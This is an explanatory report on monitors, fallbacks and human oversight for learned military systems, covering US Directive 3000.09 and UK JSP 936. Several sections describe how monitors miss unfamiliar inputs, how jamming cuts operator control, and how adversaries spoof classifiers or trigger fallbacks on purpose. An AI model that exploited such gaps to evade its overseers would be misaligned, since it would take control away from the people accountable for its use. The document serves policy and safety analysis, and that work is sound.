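# Fallback and human oversight when learned military systems meet unexpected events

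## Learned systems, unexpected events and the possible responses

A learned system has at least one function that comes from training on data, or from trial and reward, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that steers an aircraft and a program that sorts camera images by vehicle type. Armed forces already use such functions. Maven, a targeting platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite pictures, drone video and radar data to classify possible targets.

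Learned functions can fail without warning when they meet an unexpected event, meaning a condition in use that neither the training data nor the requirements covered. Designers prepare for this with monitors and fallbacks. A monitor is a separate function that watches inputs, outputs, equipment or surroundings during use and signals when one of them crosses a limit. A fallback is what the system does once it stops relying on the learned function. People can also oversee the system, either "in the loop", where they must approve each action, or "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene.

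### Why a learned function can be confidently wrong

A hypothetical small reconnaissance drone has a camera that feeds an image classifier with three classes: military truck, civilian lorry and car. Its developers collected labelled photographs rather than writing down what a military truck looks like, and a training algorithm adjusted the network's internal numbers until the outputs matched most of the labels. The result is an approximate mapping from images to labels. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), points out that the training data therefore stands in for part of the requirements.

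A typical classifier of this type computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into percentages with a formula known as softmax:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the first class about 98%. When the drone films a combine harvester, the network has no class for it and cannot return an empty result, so it computes three scores as usual. If the harvester's boxy green outline pushes the first score up to 6, the output is "military truck, 98%". That percentage only compares the listed classes with one another and does not measure how closely the picture resembles anything in the training set. Engineers call the harvester picture an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. Training constrained the scores for inputs like its examples, but for other inputs they can take almost any value. Adding an "other"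 class helps only partly, because the developers must fill that class with examples too, and they can only include unusual objects they thought of.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson's account to journalists of a test of an experimental US Air Force target recogniser. The program was first given data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. On the second sensor's data it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its own confidence figure was 90%. An operator who used that figure to decide when to check the program's output more closely would have had no reason to do so. These are an official's spoken figures for one experimental program, and the test changed both the angle and the number of missiles,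 so the result doesn't show which change caused the errors.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

Testing will find some of the cases in which a learned system fails. However, a test score supports confidence in performance on the test data, and Dstl warns that it may give little insight into when the system will fail on the data it receives in use. There are also too many possible conditions to test them all. If ten features of a scene (light, haze, height, season and so on) can each take five values, there are about 9.8 million combinations, not counting the choice of vehicle in the picture. Testers also need the right answer for each picture to mark the output, so a person usually has to label the images.

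Simulation helps developers find conditions that make a learned system fail. *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), calls it infeasible to build representative defence scenarios by hand and recommends programs that search a simulator for such conditions. It also acknowledges that simulated sensors and surroundings differ from real ones, so engineers still have to work out which simulated failures would happen in the field. Military developers also have few images to work with, because they can't film an adversary's missiles from every side in all weathers, as car companies can film pedestrians.

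Conventional systems can also fail in many ways, but engineers can list them. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues report in *Fault Management Metrics* that engineers on NASA's Space Launch System rocket identified over 16,000 ways for components to fail, grouped them into about 1,300 scenarios that could lose the mission, and reduced the analysis to somewhat more than 100 cases. They could do so because many component failures produce the same few measurable effects. Engineers have no comparable list of the images a classifier might misread.

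### The operational design domain and four kinds of unexpected event

Developers cannot test a system in every condition, so they state the conditions in which it has been shown to perform acceptably. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain, or ODD, a term that comes from self-driving cars. The drone's ODD might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres, height between 100 and 300 metres, temperate farmland and an oblique camera angle. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses "operational domain model" for the same idea in other machines. An unexpected event can occur inside or outside the ODD, and the four kinds below differ mainly in what a monitor would have to detect.

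The drone may leave its operational design domain (ODD), for example when fog comes in or when it descends to 40 metres. Height and visibility are measurable, so a simple monitor can often catch this if the developers specified the limits precisely. That is hard to do for machines meant to work in loosely defined surroundings. Performance can drop sharply outside the ODD. Air Force Times (2026), relying on Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60% overall, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It gave no figure for the analysts in the same weather, and newer versions of Maven may do better. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended domain, so they want developers to argue for its safety outside that domain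 as well. UK defence rules also address this demand.

A rare situation may arise inside the ODD, as when the combine harvester appears on a clear day, with the height within limits and the camera working. A monitor that checks only height, light and weather raises no alert, because no stated limit has been crossed. Dstl's road examples include livestock in the lane and, less obviously, the absence of something expected, such as lane markings. To catch these events, a monitor has to check whether the image itself is unfamiliar. Methods for this exist, but they also make errors.

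Sensors or other equipment may degrade. For example, mud may cover part of a camera's lens, or the camera may freeze and send the same frame repeatedly. Engineers have long experience with such faults and can often detect them by checking the equipment directly. The frozen frame is harder to notice than the mud, because each image looks normal and the fault is visible only across the sequence.

An adversary may deceive the classifier by draping a truck in netting, parking a plywood decoy in a field, or painting a pattern that shifts the network's scores. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) describes Pentagon concern about programs that detect targets where there are none and programs that miss real ones. Ordinary camouflage is already effective, according to Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He told Military Times, in a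 report carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. Engineers can estimate how often mud will land on a lens, but the frequency of deceptive inputs in testing is a poor guide to their frequency in war, because an opponent who finds a pattern that works will use it again.

These kinds of unexpected event overlap. An enemy smoke screen, for example, is a form of deception and also reduces visibility below the drone's limit. Dstl treats inputs from faulty equipment and from attackers as parts of the operational domain, in effect telling developers to expect both. That seems right for a military system, because it would be optimistic to assume a clean camera and a scene free of deception.

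### Detect, decide, act, and do it in time

Whatever the event, any supervision arrangement has to complete the same chain. Something or someone detects the event, decides what to do and acts, and the system reaches an acceptable state before harm occurs. Counting all times from the start of the event, the condition is:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

Action time continues after someone presses the button, until the system is in the acceptable state. Johnson and colleagues describe the same problem as a race between the effects of a failure and the response to it, and they insist on counting detection, diagnosis and decision along with the response. Other fields have their own names for the right-hand side, the time available. NASA's draft handbook on fault management (2012) defines "time to criticality" as the time a failure's effects take to irrevocably compromise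 an objective. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses "fault tolerant time interval" for the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. The time available is therefore often an estimate. For a learned function the starting point can also be vague, as in the harvester example, which involves no fault.

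In an example with invented timings, the drone labels the harvester a military truck and sends its position to an artillery unit, which will fire in 60 seconds. The monitor needs 5 seconds of video to flag the image as unfamiliar. An operator who is watching several screens takes 40 seconds to notice, look and judge, and the cancellation takes another 20 to reach the artillery unit. The total is 65 seconds, which is too late to stop the shot. If the monitor's signal automatically withholds the position, the total falls to perhaps 6 seconds. Alternatively, a person must approve every position before it leaves the drone. This human-in-the-loop design removes the need to cancel in time, because the artillery unit receives no position until someone approves it. However, it delays fire on every correct target, and its protection depends on how well the person can tell a harvester from a truck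 on a small screen.

A fast monitor must also be accurate. It can miss an event that it should signal, or raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Designers trade one error against the other by moving the threshold. A limit close to normal behaviour catches more events but also interrupts more good flights. Johnson and colleagues point out that a false alarm triggers a response to a failure that does not exist, so every added monitor also adds new ways for the mission to fail. A harder problem in their account is that engineers can test a detector of known failures against a list of those failures, but they have no such list for an anomaly detector, whose main purpose is to catch what nobody predicted. Any miss rate quoted for unexpected events therefore covers only events that the testers thought of.

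If detection, diagnosis, decision and response each succeed 95% of the time when the previous step has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 81% of the time. There is also not always enough time to complete these steps. NASA's guidance for spaceflight software acknowledges that engineers cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and that recovery is sometimes impossible even after detection.

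### What the system can do instead

One response is to switch to another controller, usually a simpler and conventional one. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor can override an untrusted controller to keep the system inside safe limits. The replacement has to differ from the original controller. NASA cautions that a backup of the same type can be useless when unanticipated conditions caused the failure. For example, a second neural network trained on the same photographs would probably also mistake the harvester for a truck. According to NASA, a dissimilar backup can work very well if it is properly separated from the original.

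The system can also stop, return to base, hand over to a person, or continue with reduced function. Returning requires working navigation, so a drone that falls back because of satellite jamming should not need satellites to find its way home. NASA's draft handbook states the general rule for spacecraft, which is that the fault that triggered the safe mode must not also prevent it from working. Handing over requires a person who is available, informed and quick enough. Dstl calls it unfair and unsafe to expect instant reactions in a confusing situation, and McDermid and colleagues accept that handing control back may sometimes be impracticable or even unethical. With reduced function, the drone might keep flying and filming but stop labelling vehicles.

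Engineers classify these responses by how much function the system keeps. A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state when it fails, while a fail-operational system continues its essential function. Stopping is the standard fail-safe response on the road, but its safety depends on the location. A stopped car is harmless in a parking bay but a hazard in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop safely in the air because it has to keep moving to stay up, and a drone can hover safely only until its battery runs down. A ground vehicle that halts under fire becomes an easier target.

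Sofia and colleagues go further and argue that a defence system should often keep working at reduced capacity when a civilian one would halt, since doing nothing may be enough to lose the mission. The mission does matter, but their argument combines two different losses. People may die if an aircraft's flight control stops, while a commander loses information if its target classifier stops. For the invented drone, flight control should probably be fail-operational and the classifier fail-safe, with silence as its safe state. But silence would be harmful if the classifier were used to warn troops of approaching vehicles. The white paper also proposes adjusting the acceptable level of risk during a mission, but doesn't say who may adjust it or on what evidence.

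### Arguing that the arrangement is good enough

Especially in British practice, the decision on whether these measures are enough is based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The drone's safety case would include the claims that the monitor catches unfamiliar images often enough and that the fallback finishes within the time to harm, with test results for each. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt one of those claims, such as "all the test images came from summer". Those writing the safety case must answer it or accept it as remaining risk. Dstl advises developers to look for such negative evidence deliberately, and suspects that those who find none have not looked hard enough.

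The evidence on fallback and human oversight comes from government rules, engineering designs and accidents, and not all of it involves learned systems. Neural networks flew aircraft in one engineering design and guided a taxiing aircraft by camera in another. The UK safety-case templates also concern learned systems. The self-driving cars used learned functions to perceive the road, though in civilian traffic. The Patriot missile batteries and the Watchkeeper drones ran conventional automation, with rules written by engineers, so their accidents provide evidence about operators, time pressure and fallback logic, but no direct evidence about how neural networks fail. The US directive covers both learned and conventional autonomous weapons, and the UK rules combine a policy for AI with safety regulation for military aircraft in general.

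## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its rule to stop or ask the operator

The main US policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Under its fallback rule, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from its operator. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy and binds only the department. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, points out that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. But the group credits the United States with being the first country to publish such a detailed policy.

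### Scope and definitions

The directive covers autonomy in weapons whether it comes from a neural network or from rules that a programmer wrote. It applies from design to use and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles.

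These exclusions cover some learned systems that affect who gets shot at. The directive does not apply to the invented reconnaissance drone that reports vehicles to an artillery unit, because the drone carries no weapon. A targeting platform such as Maven is probably excluded too, as long as it only supplies information, because the directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The boundary is unclear, though, since the directive lists suggesting targets to operators as a function of semi-autonomous weapons.

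Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Operator-supervised weapons, which have a human on the loop, also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the munition in the last part of its flight (terminal guidance), provided that the operator decides which target to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous. Their crews rely on procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the targets they chose.

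The 2023 text adds a definition of "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a munition to destroy any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected its targets, and the munition is autonomous. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the revision's most significant clarification in his line-by-line commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The definitions are still disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, proposes an update to them and calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

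### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither states how much judgment is appropriate or when a person has to exercise it. Since the directive permits weapons that select targets after activation, a commander can exercise that judgment before launch, when deciding where to send the weapon and for how long. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, or even on the loop, for every weapon. It does require controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

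Human Rights Watch objects that nobody can tell from the text what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. It prefers "meaningful human control", the more common phrase in international talks, and criticises the 2023 revision for deleting several references to "control". A Pentagon official said at a briefing for civil society groups that the word had raised questions about its meaning and how it differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch replies that control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

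The vaguer phrase has some merit. An air-defence battery facing a salvo of missiles and a munition searching a town for vehicles probably need different kinds of human involvement, and a single fixed level would suit neither. But officials then have to set the level for each weapon, and outsiders can't see how they do it. The distinction between judgment and control also matters when communications fail. A commander who planned an attack carefully has exercised judgment, but cannot stop the weapon once the link to it is lost.

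### Senior reviews, exemptions and the waiver

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

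Before development, the officials verify that the design follows the stop-or-ask rule, that plans for testing exist, and that the design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. Scharre considers the clause on non-targets an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong target. Before fielding, the officials verify the test results and the operators' training. They also check that monitoring is in place to catch changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This reads more like a duty to watch a weapon over its service life than a requirement for an on-board monitor that reacts within seconds.

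The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles and aircraft, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment. Autonomous weapons that target people need the review unless officials waive it. The directive does not prohibit these weapons, although Human Rights Watch wants them banned.

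In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews. The 2012 text named three officials who "may request" a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 text lists four, joined by "or", so in Scharre's reading any one of them can now ask without the others' agreement. The 2012 text also excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 text drops that exclusion, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military departments to ensure that legal reviews take place. The waiver also does not cover the policy paragraph that sets out the stop-or-ask rule, so the rule still applies to a weapon even when a waiver removes the senior officials' check that the weapon follows it.

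It is hard to tell how much effect the reviews have. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. At the 2023 briefing, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The department may simply have had no weapon that needed review, as a Congressional Research Service report suggested. The revised directive closes one gap by requiring officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. According to Scharre, the acquisition process previously had no step that forced anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review.

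### The rule in 2012 and 2023

The original rule, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included only a time limit. The revision adds other limits and makes minor wording changes.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| Source of the limits | Intentions of commander and operator | Intentions of commander and operator |
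| If the weapon cannot complete the engagement within them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Strength of the assurance | Testing, training and procedures will "ensure" this | Testing, training and procedures will provide "sufficient confidence" of this |
| Lost communications | Separate clause for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate clause |

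Scharre concludes from the new limits that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography. Human Rights Watch, which dislikes much of the revision, calls the added constraints a positive development. The text is stricter here, as both say, but it sets no maximum area or duration. The limits depend on what the commander and operator intend, and a commander could intend a search of a very large area for several days. Still, the rule requires someone to choose an area, which engineers can build into the weapon as a limit and investigators can check afterwards.

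The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" weakens the rule, as Scharre and Human Rights Watch observe. The new wording also better reflects what testing can achieve, at least for learned functions. The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects will help determine how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

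Neither of them comments on the change from "seek" to "obtain", which may matter as much in practice. If a weapon sends a question over a jammed link and gets no reply, it has sought input, so a loose reading of the 2012 wording might allow it to continue. Under the 2023 wording it must terminate the engagement, because it has not obtained any input.

### What the rule catches and what it misses

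A hypothetical example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its commander allows it 30 minutes to attack armoured vehicles inside a square five kilometres wide, if visibility is at least three kilometres. An image classifier identifies the vehicles.

The rule works well for the time limit, because an onboard clock is cheap and rarely fails, and the munition can break off when the 30 minutes are up. The area limit is harder to apply, because the munition has to determine its own position. If an enemy feeds it false satellite signals, it may compute a position inside the square while it is flying outside. The visibility limit is harder still, since the munition must estimate visibility from its own camera images or rely on a forecast. In each case, the weapon can stop or ask the operator only if something on board detects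 that a limit has been passed, and the rule leaves that detection to the designers.

Suppose that a combine harvester is working in the middle of the square, ten minutes into the flight, on a clear day. The classifier labels it an armoured vehicle with 98% confidence. The time, position and visibility are all within limits, so nothing triggers the rule and the munition attacks. Judged after the event, the directive forbids this attack, because no commander intended to hit a harvester and the engagement was therefore not "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The directive calls this an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets. But the munition's only information about the commander's intentions is the limits and the target description it was given, and it computes that the harvester matches the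 description.

The 2023 definition of "unintended engagement" covers force "against" unintended targets, whereas the older one covered force "resulting in damage to" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this change narrows the directive's purpose, because officials could ignore a strike on a proper target that also wrecks a water supply. Both definitions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which seems to resolve most of this concern. The harvester case counts as an unintended engagement under either version.

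The limits still reduce the risk of misidentification, because the classifier has fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose it mistakes 2% of harmless vehicles for targets and its errors are independent. A munition that passes 50 harmless vehicles then has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of misidentifying at least one. If a smaller area and a shorter flight cut the number of vehicles to 10, the probability falls to about 18%. Real errors are not independent, since a classifier that misreads one harvester will probably misread the next, but a smaller search still exposes fewer bystanders.

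Designers could also extend the rule by making an image's unfamiliarity one of the "operational constraints". A monitor would score how unfamiliar each image is, and the munition could attack only if the score was low. Otherwise it would have to stop or ask the operator. The directive permits such a monitor but does not require it, and the monitor would miss some unfamiliar images and flag some familiar ones. The underlying problem is older than neural networks, since the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 ran conventional automation.

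Policy partly determines how cautious the weapon should be. The directive's definition of failure covers unexpected events, including decoys, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". But the 2023 text adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets". A monitor set to stop the munition at the slightest doubt could therefore conflict with the directive's emphasis on the mission. Human Rights Watch responds that never engaging is sometimes right, for example when a weapon operates without meaningful human control.

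### The "governable" principle

Another part of the directive applies more directly to a system that behaves in unintended ways while staying within its limits. The 2023 text incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that the department will design its AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and build in a way to "disengage or deactivate" any system in use that starts to show unintended behaviour.

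The system's behaviour triggers this principle, even if the system has not passed a time or area limit. If an operator sees on video that the munition is diving at a harvester, the principle calls for a way to stop it. It also covers slower responses, such as withdrawing a whole model of munition after one bad strike. Someone or something still has to notice the problem, which for a single attack means an operator with a live picture and enough time, or an automatic check that differs from the classifier. The directive also requires programmes to demonstrate, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in use. Such corrections can only help with attacks after the one that revealed the fault.

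KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress. The office asked 10 officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which the director of the review distinguished from a binding instruction. The survey suggests that projects can easily leave monitoring after deployment undecided, but it doesn't show that anyone has breached Directive 3000.09, because some projects were at an early stage and not all of them are weapons. The Pentagon division that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled only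 three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

### Testing after changes, including retraining

A learned system can change long after its approval, for example when engineers retrain its classifier on images from a new theatre of war. The directive requires appropriate verification and testing of "any further changes" made after initial operational testing, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. This passage does not mention learning, but on a natural reading the requirement covers retraining.

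The more detailed provisions fit conventional software better. Under them, testers should identify new "operating states" and changes in the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another. For the loitering munition, the states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A programmer who adds a mode for following convoys creates a new state, and the directive calls for tests of the munition's behaviour in it. Retraining may change what the munition attacks without adding a state, because it still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order. Testers who looked only for new states would miss this change, so catching it depends on the general duty to recheck critical safety features.

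Under the 2023 text, an approved autonomous weapon also needs a new review and senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Scharre considers this requirement particularly consequential. The text does not explain how to measure such a change in a neural network. Retraining can alter millions of internal numbers and barely affect the outputs, or it can alter a few outputs that matter a great deal.

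The directive also creates a tension between fast updates and testing. It requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram autonomy algorithms on new input data, which makes sense against an enemy who changes camouflage every month, but every update needs its own tests. A weapon that kept learning during a mission would be even harder to reconcile with the directive, because it would differ from the version that was tested. The directive does not explicitly forbid such learning, but its demand for testing after any change seems to rule it out in practice, unless the developers can limit in advance what the learning may alter.

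The military departments must also monitor for changes in the environment that call for more testing, even when the software has not changed. This is useful for learned functions, since a classifier can become less accurate because the enemy has bought new vehicles. Scharre connects the provision to the brittleness of AI systems.

### When the link is jammed

If a munition reaches a limit while jamming prevents it from asking its operator for input, the rule requires it to terminate the engagement. The directive does not specify what the munition should do next. It might return, land somewhere empty or destroy itself, and each choice requires navigation or a safe place to come down. Designers must settle this in advance, because the operator won't be able to help.

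The rule's limits do not include loss of the link. An autonomous weapon that loses contact after ten minutes can continue to search and attack if it is still inside its square and within its time limit. The loss is more serious for an operator-supervised weapon, which is defined as one whose operator can intervene and terminate an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Nobody can do that with the link down. Designers can make a working link one of the operational constraints, so that the attack ends when the link fails, but an enemy could then stop the weapon at will by jamming the link.

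The 2012 Department of Defense text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be unable to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected if communications were degraded or lost. The 2023 text contains no such clause, though the practical difference may be modest. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode unless another exemption applies. The 2012 clause was also a condition for avoiding review, so officials could have approved an exception. Still, engineers using the 2023 text have to work out from the definitions what the 2012 text stated directly about lost communications.

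Another change increases the dependence on communications links. Scharre notes that the 2012 exemption for defensive weapons required people to be with the weapon, where they could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The revision also exempts networked defences supervised from elsewhere. If jamming or a fault cuts the connection, no one may be close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

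Machine vision can let a weapon finish an attack without a link to its operator. The operator picks a target on the video, and software tracks it for the last part of the flight, when jamming may cut the link. Under the US definitions, this is semi-autonomous terminal guidance because a person selected the target, and it needs no senior review. The stop-or-ask rule still applies. If the software loses the target behind trees and detects the loss, it can break off the attack. If it switches to a similar vehicle nearby and still reports a good match, nothing triggers the rule. An operator might have noticed the switch, but cannot see the video or send a command if the link is down.

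Evidence from Ukraine, whose forces the US directive doesn't bind, suggests that automatic targeting often fails to acquire a target. The Aero Center director's figure of less than half is one company's estimate, given without test conditions or a count of wrong strikes. If it is roughly right, a drone that has lost its link and follows a strict rule to terminate would often return without striking anything or be lost. That would give armed forces a strong reason to accept weaker matches, which would increase the number of attacks on the wrong object.

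### The order to update the directive in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The campaign group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at about 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. No news report of a new version appears to have followed by early December, but the Pentagon could have issued one without disclosing it publicly, as it did in April when it revised its doctrine on choosing targets.

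Bloomberg obtained that doctrine and reported on it in June, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates a move to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require completely autonomous systems, and it warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The existing policy on autonomous weapons was still in force at that time.

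The White House memorandum gives some indication of what an update might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include maintaining performance outside intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for a learned function. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum does not mention the stop-or-ask rule, so the update could keep the rule, tighten it or drop it.

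Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo issued two months after the proposal had set deadlines for establishing the command.

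## The UK rules for dependable AI and military aircraft

British policy covers more kinds of system than the US directive on autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936), applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images and to language models for personnel work. It therefore also applies to the invented reconnaissance drone, which the US directive does not cover because the drone carries no weapon. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, has a separate document on AI that can affect how an aircraft flies.

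Part 1 of JSP 936 (version 1.1, November 2024) contains the compulsory policy. The policy binds the ministry's own staff from the first idea for a system until its disposal. It applies to suppliers indirectly, because ministry teams must require the same level of confidence in products they buy.

### "Must", "should" and the room for exceptions

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to apply as far as possible. Even the compulsory requirements allow some flexibility. The cover note describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet, and teams that cannot comply are asked to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The policy also allows "tailoring" where the nature of AI makes a requirement impossible to meet, provided that the team assesses and manages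 the extra risk. But if the gaps in assurance present too much risk, the ministry must not adopt AI for that purpose.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much people will rely on the system. The "risk owner", the person accountable for a risk, judges whether the evidence is adequate. Human involvement also varies with the use. The ministry wants "meaningful human control" but accepts any "context-appropriate human involvement" that achieves it, so JSP 936 has no general rule that a person must be in the loop or on the loop.

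### Bounds, monitoring and removal from use

The Ministry of Defence assumes that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain (ODD) or free of errors inside it. Paragraph 75 therefore requires measures that bound the system's behaviour in space, time or function. The bounds in space and time resemble the area and time limits in the US stop-or-ask rule. A functional bound restricts what the system can do with its output. For example, the drone might label vehicles on an analyst's screen but be unable to send a position to the artillery unit by itself. The ministry wants bounds because they make risks easier to quantify. To work out the risk of harm from a classifier's error rate, an engineer has to know what a wrong label can cause.

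While the system is in use, paragraph 179 requires someone or something to monitor the surroundings to ensure that the system is still inside its ODD. This check can detect fog, for example. Paragraph 180 also requires monitoring to show that performance remains acceptable, which can detect repeated mislabelling of harvesters even on a clear day. Performance monitoring is harder to build because a person usually has to supply the correct labels for comparison. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert "should" also check its output.

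People also need to be able to do the work without the AI. Paragraph 129 calls it "essential" that training includes unusual situations that strain the team and trigger "reversionary ways of working". It uses neither "must" nor "should", so it is unclear how binding this is under the policy's own definitions. A separate paragraph makes training and supervision compulsory until staff are competent. For the drone, reversion means that analysts label vehicles from raw video. A unit could not do this if it had cut its analysts because the classifier did their work.

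Under paragraph 91, if a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until the appropriate level of management has reviewed it. This duty resembles the American "governable" principle, but managers decide on the withdrawal, which will usually come too late to help during the flight that revealed the problem.

Paragraph 209 requires assurance of the system's behaviour wherever it can reasonably be expected to leave its ODD, and it names adversaries as a possible cause. Teams must then carefully consider how the system should fail, including whether it should be fail-safe or fail-operational. The choice is difficult because an enemy may trigger a fallback deliberately. If the drone stops labelling whenever its monitor flags a strange pattern, an enemy could turn the classifier off by spreading patterned sheets across the fields. The fallback would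 prevent false labels, but the enemy could choose when troops lose the labels they rely on.

### Reasonably expected inputs and all the others

Two compulsory paragraphs set requirements for unfamiliar inputs that are hard to reconcile. Paragraph 78 requires the team to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to "reasonably expected inputs outside of the intended design". A team can meet this with a finite list, such as fog, a muddy lens and a frozen frame. Paragraph 171 requires a demonstration of safe behaviour on inputs outside the ODD, not just expected ones. Read literally, this covers every such input, although paragraph 73 states that people are unlikely to be able to identify every possible input outside the intended design.

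One solution is to read "reasonably expected" into paragraph 171 as well. Paragraph 209 supports this, since the duty it sets to assure behaviour outside the ODD has the same limit. But paragraph 171 would then add little to paragraph 78, and neither would cover inputs that nobody predicted.

Testers could also read paragraph 171 as calling for sampling. Suppose they show the drone 300 unfamiliar images and it responds safely every time. If the true rate of unsafe responses were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers could be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. This holds only for images drawn in the same way as the 300, and the testers can include only things they were able to imagine or film.

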